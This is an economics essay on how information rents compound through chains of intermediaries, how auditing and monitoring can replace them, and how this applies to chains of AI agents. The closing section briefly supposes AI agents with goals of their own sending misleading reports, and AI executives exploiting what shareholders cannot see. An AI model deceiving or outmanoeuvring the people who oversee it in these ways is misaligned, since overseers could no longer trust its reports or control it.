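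The ratio approaches 1 only because the suppliers' costs are independent. Suppose all the suppliers have the same cost, which they know but nobody above them does. Their bids drive the price down to that cost, so they earn no rent. But only the intermediary sees the bids. The principal does best by promising the intermediary half the earnings, which leaves the principal with 1. Dealing directly with the suppliers would bring the principal 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5 whether there are two suppliers or 100. Suppliers that depend on the same raw material, or that run the same AI model, may be close to this case.

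## How many tiers are worth having

When an intermediary adds something to the work, the principal has to weigh that gain against the rents. The hierarchy reaches its efficient depth when another tier would cost more than it adds.

### The gain that pays for a tier

When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and some suppliers refuse, a principal with m intermediaries expects a profit of v²/2ᵐ⁺², where v is the value of the work. Each added intermediary halves this profit if v stays the same. If the new tier also multiplies v by g, profit changes by a factor of g²/2. The tier therefore raises profit only if g² is more than 2, so it must make the work at least 41% more valuable.

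Extra value widens the principal's margin on each deal and also justifies a higher offer, which more suppliers accept. With a tier that lowers the suppliers' costs, the principal still promises v/2, so the only gain is that more suppliers accept what reaches them. Such a tier has to cut costs in half to pay for itself.

The efficient depth is finite only because each new tier usually adds a smaller percentage than the last, as the easiest ways to divide the work come first. If every tier added the same percentage, the principal would want either no intermediaries or an endless chain of them. In the next table, the first intermediary raises the value of the work by 100%, the second by 60%, the third by 36%, and so on.

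| Intermediaries (m) | Gain from the last one added | Value of the work | Principal expects, no upfront payment | Principal expects, full upfront payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 3.20 | 0.64 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 36% | 4.35 | 0.59 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 22% | 5.29 | 0.44 | 4.29 |

Without upfront payments, the principal stops at two intermediaries, because a third would add only 36%. If the intermediaries can pay in full for their positions, rents no longer depend on the length of the chain, and any g above 1 is enough to justify another tier. The principal then keeps adding tiers until the gains run out or some other cost, such as salaries, exceeds them.

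An intermediary that can lose even a little money doesn't have to add as much to be worth having. For work worth 1, the first intermediary has to add 41% if it can lose nothing, 26% if it can lose 0.05, and 11% if it can lose 0.1.

When the gains from successive tiers do not shrink steadily, the principal should compare whole chains instead of testing one tier at a time. Suppose a first intermediary would raise the value by only 20% but would make it possible to hire a second who doubles it. The first fails the test by itself, but the two together are worth having because they multiply the value by 2.4, and two tiers need to multiply it by more than 2.

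### What moves the threshold

The required gain of 41% changes with the spread of costs, but it never exceeds about 44%. For the spreads cᵃ, a tier pays if g is more than ((a + 1)/a) raised to the power a/(a + 1). The required gain is 24% when a is 0.1, 41% when a is 1, and 20% when a is 4. A tier takes the largest share of profit when most suppliers have high costs, but that is also when profit responds most strongly to the value of the work.

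Competition among intermediaries lowers the threshold further. If the intermediaries at each tier compete on how many suppliers they sign up, the required gain is 22% with two rivals, 10% with five and 5% with ten.

The threshold for adding a tier is also lower when the work is already very valuable. If the work is worth 10, as in the earlier example of guaranteed delivery, the first intermediary needs to add only 10%, the second 20%, and the third 39%. After that, the threshold is 41% again.

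The principal rejects some tiers that would increase the parties' total gain. Suppose an intermediary would raise the value of the work from 1 to 1.35. The total gain would rise from 0.375 to 0.399, but the principal's share would fall from 0.25 to 0.228. The intermediary would earn 0.114 and could easily compensate the principal if it had money at the start. Intermediaries' lack of money therefore makes some hierarchies too short, as well as making long ones wasteful.

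### Can a long hierarchy survive competition?

McAfee and McMillan argue that hierarchies need rents to function, and that a firm with a long hierarchy may therefore not be viable in a competitive industry. The threshold makes this argument testable.

Suppose many firms sell the same product. Setting up a firm costs 1, and each firm then has one job done by a supplier whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Some firms deal with their supplier directly, while others use an intermediary, which raises the job's output by 30%.

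If the product sells for 10, the firm with the intermediary earns 11 before the set-up cost, compared with 9 for the firm without one. But such profits attract new firms, and the price falls. Below a price of about 3.3, the firm without an intermediary earns more. At a price of 2, it earns 1 and just breaks even, while the firm with an intermediary earns 0.85 and cannot cover its set-up cost.

The result changes if the intermediary raises output by 50%. New firms then enter until the price reaches 1.89, where the firm with the intermediary breaks even. The firm without one earns only 0.89 at that price, so the shorter hierarchy disappears.

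Competition therefore eliminates tiers that add less than the threshold, including some that were profitable when margins were high, but a long hierarchy can survive if each of its tiers meets the threshold. This holds only if a rival can manage with fewer tiers. If the work could not be done without the intermediary that adds 30%, the price would settle at 2.18, and customers would pay the rents.

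Competition among firms does not remove the rents inside them either. In the industry where the intermediary adds 50%, the owners make no profit after set-up costs, but each intermediary still expects to earn 0.5 and each supplier 0.25. Those rents are part of the owner's production costs, much like wages. Only competition for the intermediary's own position, or an upfront payment for it, would reduce them.

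Long hierarchies lose more business to competitors when customers can easily switch. In the earlier example with variable orders, each added tier cuts the order by 75% if a 1% rise in cost reduces it by 2%, and by 97% if the same rise reduces it by 5%, as it might for a firm with close competitors.

### Williamson's fixed loss

A firm can also have a limited depth for reasons unrelated to rents. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, simply assumed that some output is lost at every level of management. Mookherjee sets out the simplest version of the model, which uses five quantities besides the number of levels, n:

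- s is the span of control, the number of people each manager oversees.
- ā is the retention rate, the share of output that survives each level.
- β is the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below.
- w₀ is the wage of a production worker.
- P is the price of a unit of output, after the cost of materials.

The owner is the top level and the production workers are the bottom one, so a firm with n levels has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. Its profit is

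P(ās)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀(sⁿ⁻¹ + βsⁿ⁻² + … + βⁿ⁻¹).

The first term is revenue. The second is the wage bill, starting with the production workers and ending with the owner's own pay.

Suppose each manager oversees five people, each level retains 90% of output, pay rises 30% per level, and the product sells for twice a worker's wage. The results below set that wage at 1.

| Levels (n) | Production workers | Revenue | Wages | Profit | Cost per unit of output |
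|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 25 | 40.5 | 33.2 | 7.3 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 125 | 182.3 | 168.1 | 14.1 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 625 | 820.1 | 843.6 | −23.5 | 2.06 |

The best depth is four levels, with two tiers of managers between the owner and the workers. The firm stops growing because revenue per worker falls by 10% with each added level, from 1.8 with two levels to 1.31 with five. Managers' pay is not the limit, since higher levels have fewer managers per worker and the wage bill per worker levels off at about 1.35.

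Small changes in retention greatly change the size of the best firm. If each level retains 80% of output, the best firm has two levels and five workers. At 95%, it has eight levels and 78,125 workers. An estimate of ā would have to be very accurate to predict the size of a real firm.

The best depth also depends on the price. If the price drops by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, the firm should have three levels instead of four. This doesn't clearly support the view that competition shortens hierarchies, because the cost per unit rises with every level (last column of the table), so one-person firms can undersell all the others. If anyone could set up a firm, the price would fall to 1 and no hierarchy would survive.

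This is because managers in this version of the model let one owner run a larger firm but do not make anyone more productive. The model can explain how large a firm an owner would want at a given price, but it would need something like the gain g to explain why hierarchies exist in competitive industries.

Setting ā to 0.5 matches the loss per tier in the one-supplier example. With the other numbers unchanged, a second level is then worth adding only if the price is at least 3.5 times the wage. The minimum is 7.2 times the wage for a third level and 14.4 times for a fourth, so each doubling of the price again supports about one more level.

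Williamson also considered a version in which managers with more subordinates lose more control over them. In this version, larger firms have more levels and fewer subordinates per manager. Mookherjee notes that this result seems to depend on the formula Williamson chose for the loss of control.

### When supervision sets a limit

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that shirking alone need not limit a firm's size.

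Suppose a full week's work produces 1. An owner supervises five workers, checking them at random. Each works 80% of the week and costs 0.5 in wages on average. The firm makes 1.5 after wages, more than the 1 the owner could produce by working alone.

The owner now makes those five people supervisors and checks them as often as before. They too work 80% of the week, so each can watch only four workers as closely as the owner watched five. The firm has 20 workers and makes 3.5. With another layer, it has 80 workers and makes 11.5.

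Because supervisors slack, the firm has one fewer subordinate per supervisor at every layer, but this loss does not build up from one layer to the next. Workers at the bottom of a ten-layer firm are monitored as closely as those in a one-layer firm and work just as hard.

Calvo and Wellisz found that a limit can appear if employees can tell when somebody is watching them, because they then work only at those times. An hour of work requires an hour of supervision, which requires an hour of supervision from the layer above. An owner with a 40-hour week can get no more than 40 hours of work out of the firm, however many layers it has. Surprise checks remove this limit, because one hour of a supervisor's time can keep several people working.

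The same article gives a reason for paying people at higher levels more, even if they are no more able than those below them. Williamson had to assume this difference in pay.

Mookherjee describes two later models in which nobody can observe supervisors' effort directly. In Datta (1996), the firm judges supervisors by their workers' output. In Tsumagari (1999), supervisors' areas overlap and the firm compares their reports, so it can grow by adding supervisors side by side instead of in layers. Neither model produces a limit under reasonable conditions.

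Collusion between supervisors and workers could limit a firm's size. In an example by Datta, the firm deters collusion by looking for inconsistencies between audits at successive layers, but such inconsistencies become less likely as the firm grows. In Tsumagari's model, however, collusion does not limit the firm. Mookherjee thinks collusion probably helps to explain why large organizations are less productive and why their middle managers earn large rents, but concludes that economists still lack a workable model of firm size based on it.

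Yingyi Qian (1994) obtained a limit by changing how supervisors affect output. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, a lazy supervisor does harm only by letting subordinates slack off. In Qian's, as Mookherjee describes it, the firm's revenue also depends directly on the effort of every supervisor in the chain. If everyone works at 90% of full effort, a worker with three supervisors above produces 0.9⁴, or 66%, of full output. With nine supervisors above, the worker produces 35%.

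Whether this limits the firm depends on how unpleasant full effort is. If employees can only work fully or not at all, the owner pays them to work fully, nothing is lost along the chain, and the firm can again grow without limit. If full effort is so unpleasant that no pay would induce it, everyone falls a little short and the shortfalls compound along the chain.

In Qian's model, employees lose their whole wage if the firm catches them shirking. When a supervisor has five subordinates, each faces a one-in-five chance of being checked, so an employee whose effort costs 0.2 needs a wage of 1 to make shirking unattractive. With ten subordinates, the wage has to be 2. The owner can therefore avoid adding layers by giving each supervisor more subordinates, but must then pay higher wages.

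Mookherjee objects that Qian does not explain why a supervisor's effort matters beyond its effect on subordinates. Managers may do other useful things, but the model leaves them out. Qian therefore still assumes the loss that limits the firm, as Williamson did, although incentives now determine the level of effort.

McAfee and McMillan's account does better on this point, because the loss at each tier follows from what the parties know and can afford. But it applies only when several conditions hold at once, while messages can become garbled in almost any organization.

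### Evidence from large manufacturers

Few studies have tested these ideas on real firms. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2003) used 1998 data on 784 American manufacturers, each with sales of more than $500 million, to test four drawbacks of size that Williamson listed in a 1975 book. These were that employees become alienated, executives lose touch, large firms find it hard to reward individual performance, and information becomes distorted as it passes between levels.

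None of these is easy to observe, so Canbäck chose a stand-in for each, then used a statistical method called structural equation modelling to estimate at once how all of them were related to growth and profitability. The next table shows the main results. An effect of −0.5 means that a firm one standard deviation above average on that factor is predicted to be half a standard deviation lower on growth or profitability, if the other factors are equal.

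| Factor | Measure | Firms with data | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienated employees | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Executives out of touch | Age of the company; executives' years with the firm | 638; 163 | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| Weak individual incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Distorted information | Number of levels in the hierarchy | 386 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
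| Economies of scale | Fixed costs squared, divided by sales | 752 | – | +0.48* |

(An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Canbäck concludes that large firms suffer from bureaucracy but benefit from economies of scale, and that the two effects tend to cancel out. This would explain why large firms' performance has little direct relationship to their size. Firms with independent divisions seemed to do better, as did those that stayed close to their core activities.

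The number of levels is the most relevant measure for judging efficient depth, but its effects cannot be distinguished from zero. Canbäck also estimated a model without the weakest links. Deeper firms were again less profitable, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five, and Canbäck calls the result inconclusive.

This test could easily have missed a real effect of depth. The firms averaged 7.9 levels with a standard deviation of only 0.8, and none had more than ten. The number of levels also closely followed the number of employees, which makes it hard to separate the effect of depth from that of size. And if firms choose their depth sensibly, those with more levels gain more from them, so comparing firms would show little relationship between depth and profit even if every tier were expensive.

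The stronger results have problems too. Old companies often belong to mature industries that grow slowly, so the large effect on growth may have nothing to do with out-of-touch executives. Canbäck could not adjust for industry and recommends that later studies focus on a single industry. Age also enters the model twice. It is part of the measure of out-of-touch executives, which has an effect of −0.46 on profitability, and it has a direct effect of +0.39 because old firms are the ones that have survived.

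Canbäck writes that most coefficients in the full model are significant at the 5% level, but according to the test values in the same table, only three of the 13 effects on growth and profitability are. The study also covers a single year and only large firms still in business, so it cannot show what happened to firms that added too many tiers and failed.

Canbäck argues more broadly that some limit exists. No American company at the time had more than a million employees, and large manufacturers' share of the economy had not grown as it would have if bigger firms were always cheaper to run. This is reasonable evidence that something limits how large firms grow, but it fits every theory of the limit equally well.

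### Rents or lost messages?

Canbäck's data cannot separate the effects of rents from those of poor communication, because the study uses the number of levels as a proxy for both. It lists McAfee and McMillan's article among its sources on distorted communication. None of its measures covers what managers know about costs, what they pay the tier below or how much they could afford to lose.

High labour costs per employee, which Canbäck treats as a sign of alienation, might reflect rents. Canbäck's theory is that large firms must pay people more to put up with working there, but labour costs per employee would also be high if managers in deep hierarchies earn rents.

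It is similarly hard to tell why profit rises after a firm cuts a tier of management. The tier may have been taking a rent, garbling messages or supervising badly, and removing it would end all three at once. The firm may also have cut the tier because new software had made it unnecessary, in which case the rise in profit is weak evidence of what the tier used to cost.

Markups in subcontracting show how much of the price each tier keeps, but not how much of that is rent. In the one-supplier example, an auditor would see each intermediary pass on half of what it received. The invoices would look the same if each intermediary spent the other half on planning, insurance and equipment. To measure the rent, the auditor would need to know what each intermediary's own work had cost.

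Invoices also cover only completed jobs, so they leave out worthwhile jobs that suppliers turn down. A study of markups would therefore have to include failed negotiations and refused offers.

The theories differ in which changes would help. Without changing its managers or reporting lines, a firm could let the owner see what each supplier receives. It could also let a second manager approach the same supplier. Either change should reduce rents without making messages clearer as they pass between levels. If suppliers then get higher offers and more work gets done, rents were probably part of the problem. Better reporting of technical details would test for misunderstandings instead, since it could prevent them without changing each manager's margin.

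## How verification turns rents into inspection costs

A principal that can check what the parties below it know can pay for the check instead of paying them a rent for knowing it. The check may cost more or less than the rent. It can also cover the wrong thing, come too late or depend on somebody who takes bribes.

### Four things a principal can check

The principal could check whether the work is good, what it cost, what each party paid the tier below, or what a party knew when it signed. Only the last three checks affect the rents that come from private costs.

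Suppose the principal in the one-supplier example, with v = 1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, can test the finished work perfectly and for free. A supplier with a cost of 0.2 still accepts the usual offer of 0.5 and keeps 0.3, because the principal cannot tell from flawless work what it cost to produce. Checking quality does reduce the liability rent from hidden action. In the earlier example, a principal that could see the supplier's care would pay 0.1 for it instead of 0.3 on average.

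With three intermediaries, the principal's expected payoff is only 0.031. Seeing the price the supplier receives would raise it to 0.25, and seeing the supplier's cost would raise it to 0.5.

Upfront fees depend on what the intermediary knows beforehand, and they fail if it has already sounded out the supplier. The principal will find this hard to rule out, because even records that can confirm a conversation seldom prove that none took place.

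### What an audit is worth

Suppose an audit costs the principal k and reveals one party's cost exactly. For an intermediary that does none of the work, that cost is the price it paid the tier below. The principal audits every party on each job and pays each one its verified cost. With m intermediaries, it needs m + 1 audits per job, so it wants the job done only if the supplier's cost is at most 1 − (m + 1)k. Its expected profit is

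(1 − (m + 1)k)²/2.

If the principal can instead audit the supplier directly and make every payment in the chain equal to the result, it needs only one audit, and its expected payoff is (1 − k)²/2 at any depth. The next table compares the two methods with paying rents, and its last two columns show how low the cost of an audit must be for auditing to be better.

| Intermediaries (m) | Profit, paying rents | Profit, auditing every party at k = 0.05 | Profit, auditing only the supplier at k = 0.05 | Highest k worth paying, every party | Highest k worth paying, only the supplier |
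|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.451 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.320 | 0.451 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Rents halve the principal's profit at every tier, while audits add a fixed sum per tier to the cost of the job. If the principal has to audit everyone, a longer chain requires more audits, so each must cost less for auditing to be worthwhile. An audit that bypasses the intermediaries and checks the supplier directly can cost more in a longer chain and still be worthwhile, because it replaces larger rents.

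Audits also change the efficient depth. When the principal audits every party, a new tier is worth adding if it raises the value of the work by more than k. If the work is worth 1 and k is 0.05, the tier must add more than 5%, compared with 41% when the principal pays rents. In the earlier example, where successive intermediaries raised the value by 100%, 60%, 36% and so on, the principal would stop at ten intermediaries with audits at 0.05 each, rather than at two with rents.

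These figures take the supplier's cost as given. But accounts show what a supplier spent, which may be more than necessary, and a supplier that recovers everything it spends has no reason to spend less. Suppose it could reduce its cost from 0.5 to 0.3 through extra effort that it counts as a loss of 0.05. At a fixed price, it would gain 0.15 by making the effort. If the principal reimbursed its verified cost, it would lose 0.05, so it wouldn't make the effort.

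### Auditing only the expensive claims

The principal does not have to audit everyone. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income. The other cannot see that income unless the first pays to have it verified. Without verification, the payment between them has to be the same whatever the income, because the informed party would otherwise claim whichever income required the smallest payment. Townsend first considers contracts that either always or never verify a given claim, and finds that the best ones verify only low incomes.

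This resembles an ordinary loan, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum if its project does well and lets the lender inspect its accounts if it defaults. Suppose a project's return is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an audit costs the lender 0.1, and the lender needs to earn 0.3 on average after paying for audits. If the lender took a share of the return, it would have to audit every time and take 80% of the return. With a loan, the borrower owes 0.44, and the lender audits only the 44% of projects that return less than that, taking whatever they made.

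A principal buying work should be suspicious of high reported costs rather than low reported incomes. In Baron and Besanko (1984), *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, a regulator sets a firm's prices according to the costs the firm reports. The regulator audits the firm if those costs are high, and orders a refund to consumers if the actual costs are lower than the report implied.

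In the one-supplier example, the principal could offer a low price without an audit and let a supplier with higher costs request an audit and collect its verified cost. Raising the unaudited price slightly saves the principal k if the supplier no longer needs an audit, but the principal pays slightly more if the supplier would have accepted the lower price. These two effects balance when the price equals k, so that is the best unaudited price.

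If k is 0.2, suppliers with costs below 0.2 take the unaudited price, those with costs between 0.2 and 0.8 ask for an audit, and the rest don't do the work. The principal's expected payoff is 0.34, compared with 0.32 if it audits everyone and 0.25 if it audits nobody. This method makes audits worth using whenever k is below 0.5, whereas auditing everyone is worthwhile only when k is below 0.29. The principal still pays a rent to the cheapest suppliers, because that costs less than auditing them.

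### Random audits and penalties

A principal that can punish lies does not have to audit every high claim. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 0.2 considers claiming 0.6. It gains 0.4 if it is not audited, but if it is, it receives only its true cost and pays a fine T. The supplier expects no gain from lying if the probability of an audit is at least 0.4/(0.4 + T).

| Fine for lying | Share of claims to audit | Average cost of auditing a claim, if k = 0.2 |
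|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 3.6 | 10% | 0.020 |
| 39.6 | 1% | 0.002 |

Rare audits deter a supplier from lying only if the penalty is large, so small penalties require frequent audits. If there is no penalty, the supplier has nothing to lose by lying, and the principal has to audit every claim that could be false.

Townsend showed that random verification can leave both parties better off than a contract that verifies every low claim. If an agent caught lying loses everything it has, auditing low claims with a probability slightly below one is still enough to keep it honest, and the parties save on verification. With unlimited penalties, audits could be so rare that the parties would do almost as well as if verification were free.

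Limited liability also raises the cost of auditing. An intermediary that cannot pay for its position cannot pay a fine either, so the parties that collect the largest rents because they lack money are also the most expensive to audit.

The principal can partly avoid this by auditing before it pays. If the supplier in the example has already done the work, a principal that catches it lying can refuse to pay, and the supplier loses the 0.2 it spent. Auditing two claims in three is then enough, even without a fine. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) draws a similar distinction for a planner that gives a resource to one of several applicants. The planner can withhold the resource if it audits first, but if it audits afterwards, the winner has already had the benefit.

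A bonus for passing an audit would also give the supplier something to lose. With a bonus of 0.4, the principal could audit half the claims instead of all of them. But if k is 0.2, an honest principal would spend an average of 0.3 per claim, with 0.2 going to bonuses and 0.1 to audits. Auditing every claim without a bonus would cost only 0.2 per claim.

The principal may also have too few auditors to check every agent. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides a good among several agents, who each want as much as possible, and can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines random audits of particular claims with distorted allocations. Scarce audits therefore replace only part of the distortion that private information causes.

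Penalties matter even more when audits are inaccurate. If an audit detects a lie only half the time, the principal needs twice as many audits. With a fine of 0.1, the principal would have to catch 80% of lies, but auditing every claim would catch only 50%.

### Keeping the promise to audit

When audits deter all lying, they never catch anyone, because everyone they check is telling the truth. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) points out that this happens under the best rule for a principal who verifies the claims of people taking part in a joint decision.

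A principal that knows everyone is honest would rather not pay for audits. But if suppliers expect it to skip them, they will start to lie. The figures above therefore assume that the principal can commit to audits that look like a waste of money at the time.

In Melumad and Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), a government that cannot commit directly to a policy for auditing income tax can do as well as one that can, by handing the audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. It cannot do as well by keeping control of the audits and committing to the same totals. Verification can thus be a reason to add a party to the hierarchy, but that party has incentives of its own.

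### Who checks the checker

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

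A worthless audit can leave the principal worse off than no audit. Suppose the principal deals directly with a supplier and promises to pay any verified cost up to 1 − k. If the auditor approves every claim, every supplier claims 1 − k, and the principal has nothing left after paying for the audit. Offering 0.5 without an audit would have earned it 0.25. If k is 0.05, the audited contract does worse than that offer once about 45% of audits are worthless.

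An approved false claim hurts the principal equally whether the auditor was bribed or mistaken. A second auditor helps only if the two do not fail together. Suppose an auditor approves false claims 30% of the time and an audit costs 0.05. The principal expects 0.316 with one auditor and 0.369 with two whose failures are independent. If both auditors always miss the same lies, it expects only 0.284, because it pays for a second audit and learns nothing new.

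Penalties make bribery more attractive. A supplier that falsely claims 0.6 and faces a fine of 3.6 would pay up to 4 to keep the lie hidden, compared with 0.4 without the fine. Large fines let a principal audit rarely, but they also raise the bribes its auditors can expect. The principal can reward auditors for exposing lies, but a large reward gives them a reason to falsely accuse honest suppliers.

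*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of monitors in which each one checks the previous one's accusation. Each monitor can investigate at a cost, accuse the previous monitor without investigating, or drop the case. A monitor who discovers a false accusation can also take a bribe to hide it.

Suppose a monitor earns 10 for an accusation, and the next monitor always investigates but detects only half of all false accusations. The fine for a false accusation must be at least 20 to discourage it. An accuser who gets caught would pay a bribe of up to 20 to avoid that fine, so the next monitor needs a reward of at least 20 for exposing the lie. With that reward, the fine for a false accusation by the next monitor must be at least 40. Rewards double at each level, much as the required price doubles with each intermediary.

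Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in such a chain both investigates and reports truthfully. The result assumes that all the monitors care only about money and that any two neighbours can make corrupt deals, so it need not hold if somebody in the chain is honest for other reasons.

The principal can also test the checker with a question whose answer it already knows. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills. Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. She pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall on those nights and none on the others. Similarly, airport security agencies superimpose pictures of bombs on X-ray screens, and clients on Mechanical Turk include images whose quality they already know.

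Suppose counting the till takes Bob effort worth 5, and Ann takes money from it on one night in 20. She pays him 100 for correctly reporting a shortfall and 5.26 for correctly reporting that nothing is missing. On average, Bob is paid 10 if he counts and 5 if he always gives the same answer without counting. The extra 5 covers his effort, so counting leaves him no worse off. Ann cannot pay less on average and still have Bob count unless he can pay her something when he is wrong.

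Bob earns 10 for work that costs him 5. Under limited liability, the checker also collects a rent, which the principal has to include in k. An audit that takes 0.15 of effort would be worth using on every claim of a single supplier if the principal paid only 0.15 for it. If the auditor has to earn twice that, the audit costs 0.30, just over the threshold of 0.29.

Planted tests fail if the checker finds out which cases are tests. In Rahman's version with a worker and a monitor, the owner occasionally tells the worker in secret to slack off and pays the monitor for noticing. If the worker tells the monitor about the instruction, both can avoid effort. Keeping the two apart makes such deals harder. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) describes a protocol for clients who hire contractors to run computations. It assigns each contractor a randomly chosen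 verifier, prevents the two from communicating, and offers each a bounty for catching the other cheating. The protocol checks whether the contractor did the computation properly, so it would not reveal a rent the contractor earns from private knowledge of its costs.

Mookherjee describes a 1993 model in which an outside auditor cross-checks internal auditors who may be colluding with workers. But the outside auditor must itself be trustworthy, and monitors who depend on one another can all stop working at the same time.

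Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, avoid this problem by starting with what the principal knows. In their model, agents investigate related questions, and the closer two questions are, the more likely they are to have the same answer. The principal knows the answer to one question and uses it to check the agent working on the nearest one. That agent then has a reason to work whatever the others do, so the principal can use that agent's report to check the next agent, and so on. If agents checked each other in a circle, the principal could pay less, but each agent might slack because it expected the others to.

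Suppose an investigation costs an agent 5, each question has two equally likely answers, and neighbouring questions have the same answer 90% of the time. An agent that earns 12.5 for matching its neighbour's report will do the work, and receives 11.25 on average. Paying three agents in a chain, each checked against its neighbour, costs 33.8 on average. If the principal checked all three against its own answer, it would have to pay 38.8, because its answer is a poorer guide to the more distant questions. A check that reaches past several tiers saves the most rent, but only if the principal understands the work well enough to carry it out.

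In this model, the cost of checking an agent depends only on the distance between the agent's question and its checker's, so costs add up along the chain instead of multiplying. The principal can save money by assigning questions close to its own, but it would learn more from more varied questions. Ichihashi and colleagues show that the principal can largely avoid this tradeoff by assigning questions at random and in secret. Most agents then work on distant questions, but none can rule out that someone with a nearby question can check its answer.

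## Which chains of AI agents would contain rents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It can hand parts of the task to other agents, which can do the same. Such a chain resembles a hierarchy of managers or contractors, but its agents do not always have a reason to charge for what they know.

Three questions decide whether a party in a chain can earn a rent:

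- Does it want something different from the party above?
- Does it know something that the party above does not?
- Is it impossible to charge or penalize it enough to take the gain back?

A party earns a rent only if it has private information to charge for, its aims differ from those of the party hiring it, and it cannot pay in advance, before it learns that information. A party with the same aims would report its true cost when asked, and one that could pay in advance would hand over the expected rent at signing.

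For AI agents, the answers depend mainly on whose interests each agent serves.

| Whom the agents serve | Different aims? | Private knowledge? | Impossible to charge or penalize enough? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | No, if training worked | Yes | Seldom matters | Communication costs and errors, but no rents |
| Different firms | Yes, through their owners | Yes | Often | Rents that can compound |
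| Goals of their own | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the agent values | Misleading reports, and rents only if the principal pays for honesty |

### Agents that serve one owner

In 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that companies staffed by AI could grow far larger than today's. Large companies can spread their fixed costs, and monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, and beyond some size it outweighs these gains. Dai attributed most of that cost to people wanting different things. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the workers could get the truth from each other just by asking. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

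If all the agents in the one-supplier example share the principal's aims, the principal only has to tell them that the work is worth 1. The agent at the bottom does the job whenever its cost is below 1, so the total gain is 0.5 however long the chain is. With three self-interested intermediaries, the total gain was 0.061.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that bureaucracy and conflicting interests hold back organizations run by people, but that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. He added that such a system could keep secrets more easily, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire.

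Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company of this kind, in which copies of an AI chief executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and a central AI absorbs what the copies learn. Patel asks why such a company would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needed. Such copying would make merging a better remedy for stacked rents than it is today, because a faithful copy, unlike a department's manager, would keep no rent for itself.

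Patel was only 25% sure of this picture, and the essay gives reasons why one company might not take over everything. A firm can judge its plans by its profits and losses, but a very large firm could become less subject to that test. It could copy workers but not a rival's data, such as the driving records behind Tesla's software. Patel also expects a worse conflict at the top, between AI executives who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing. A rent could arise at that one tier rather than at every tier.

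Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling but raised two difficulties. In his experience, the trouble in large companies was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, not that people's aims conflicted. Explaining all of it might take too much effort even among workers who agreed. Shah also noted that AI might arrive as many separate services, each optimized for one task, as the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed, and that these services would probably have conflicts of interest.

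Dai accepted the point about separate services and thought it gave companies a reason to prefer a single unified AI. On communication, Dai borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's idea that each division could operate like a separate company but charge other divisions efficient prices instead of the most profitable ones. Head office would step in only when coordination was worth the effort, so the company could keep growing without anyone understanding the whole plan.

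Shah objected that the divisions would no longer have to compete. Dai replied that the company could track each division's profits and close the ones that lost money. Shah suspected that the company might have no replacement for a division it closed, but came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger cost. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

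Dai's argument holds up well on the narrower question of rents. A fixed loss from passing each message adds up along the chain, while rents multiply. For example, if passing a message from one tier to the next reduces the total gain by 0.01, an instruction that goes through three intermediaries crosses four links, and the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.46.

Agents with one owner may still know different things, sometimes by design. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes a business system in which an agent that receives a subtask returns only a short summary, so the agent above doesn't have to read everything. Delegation worked fairly reliably with the two strongest of the six models in the study, which scored about 0.85, but models built for speed scored below 0.5. These failures are a control loss from which nobody profits.

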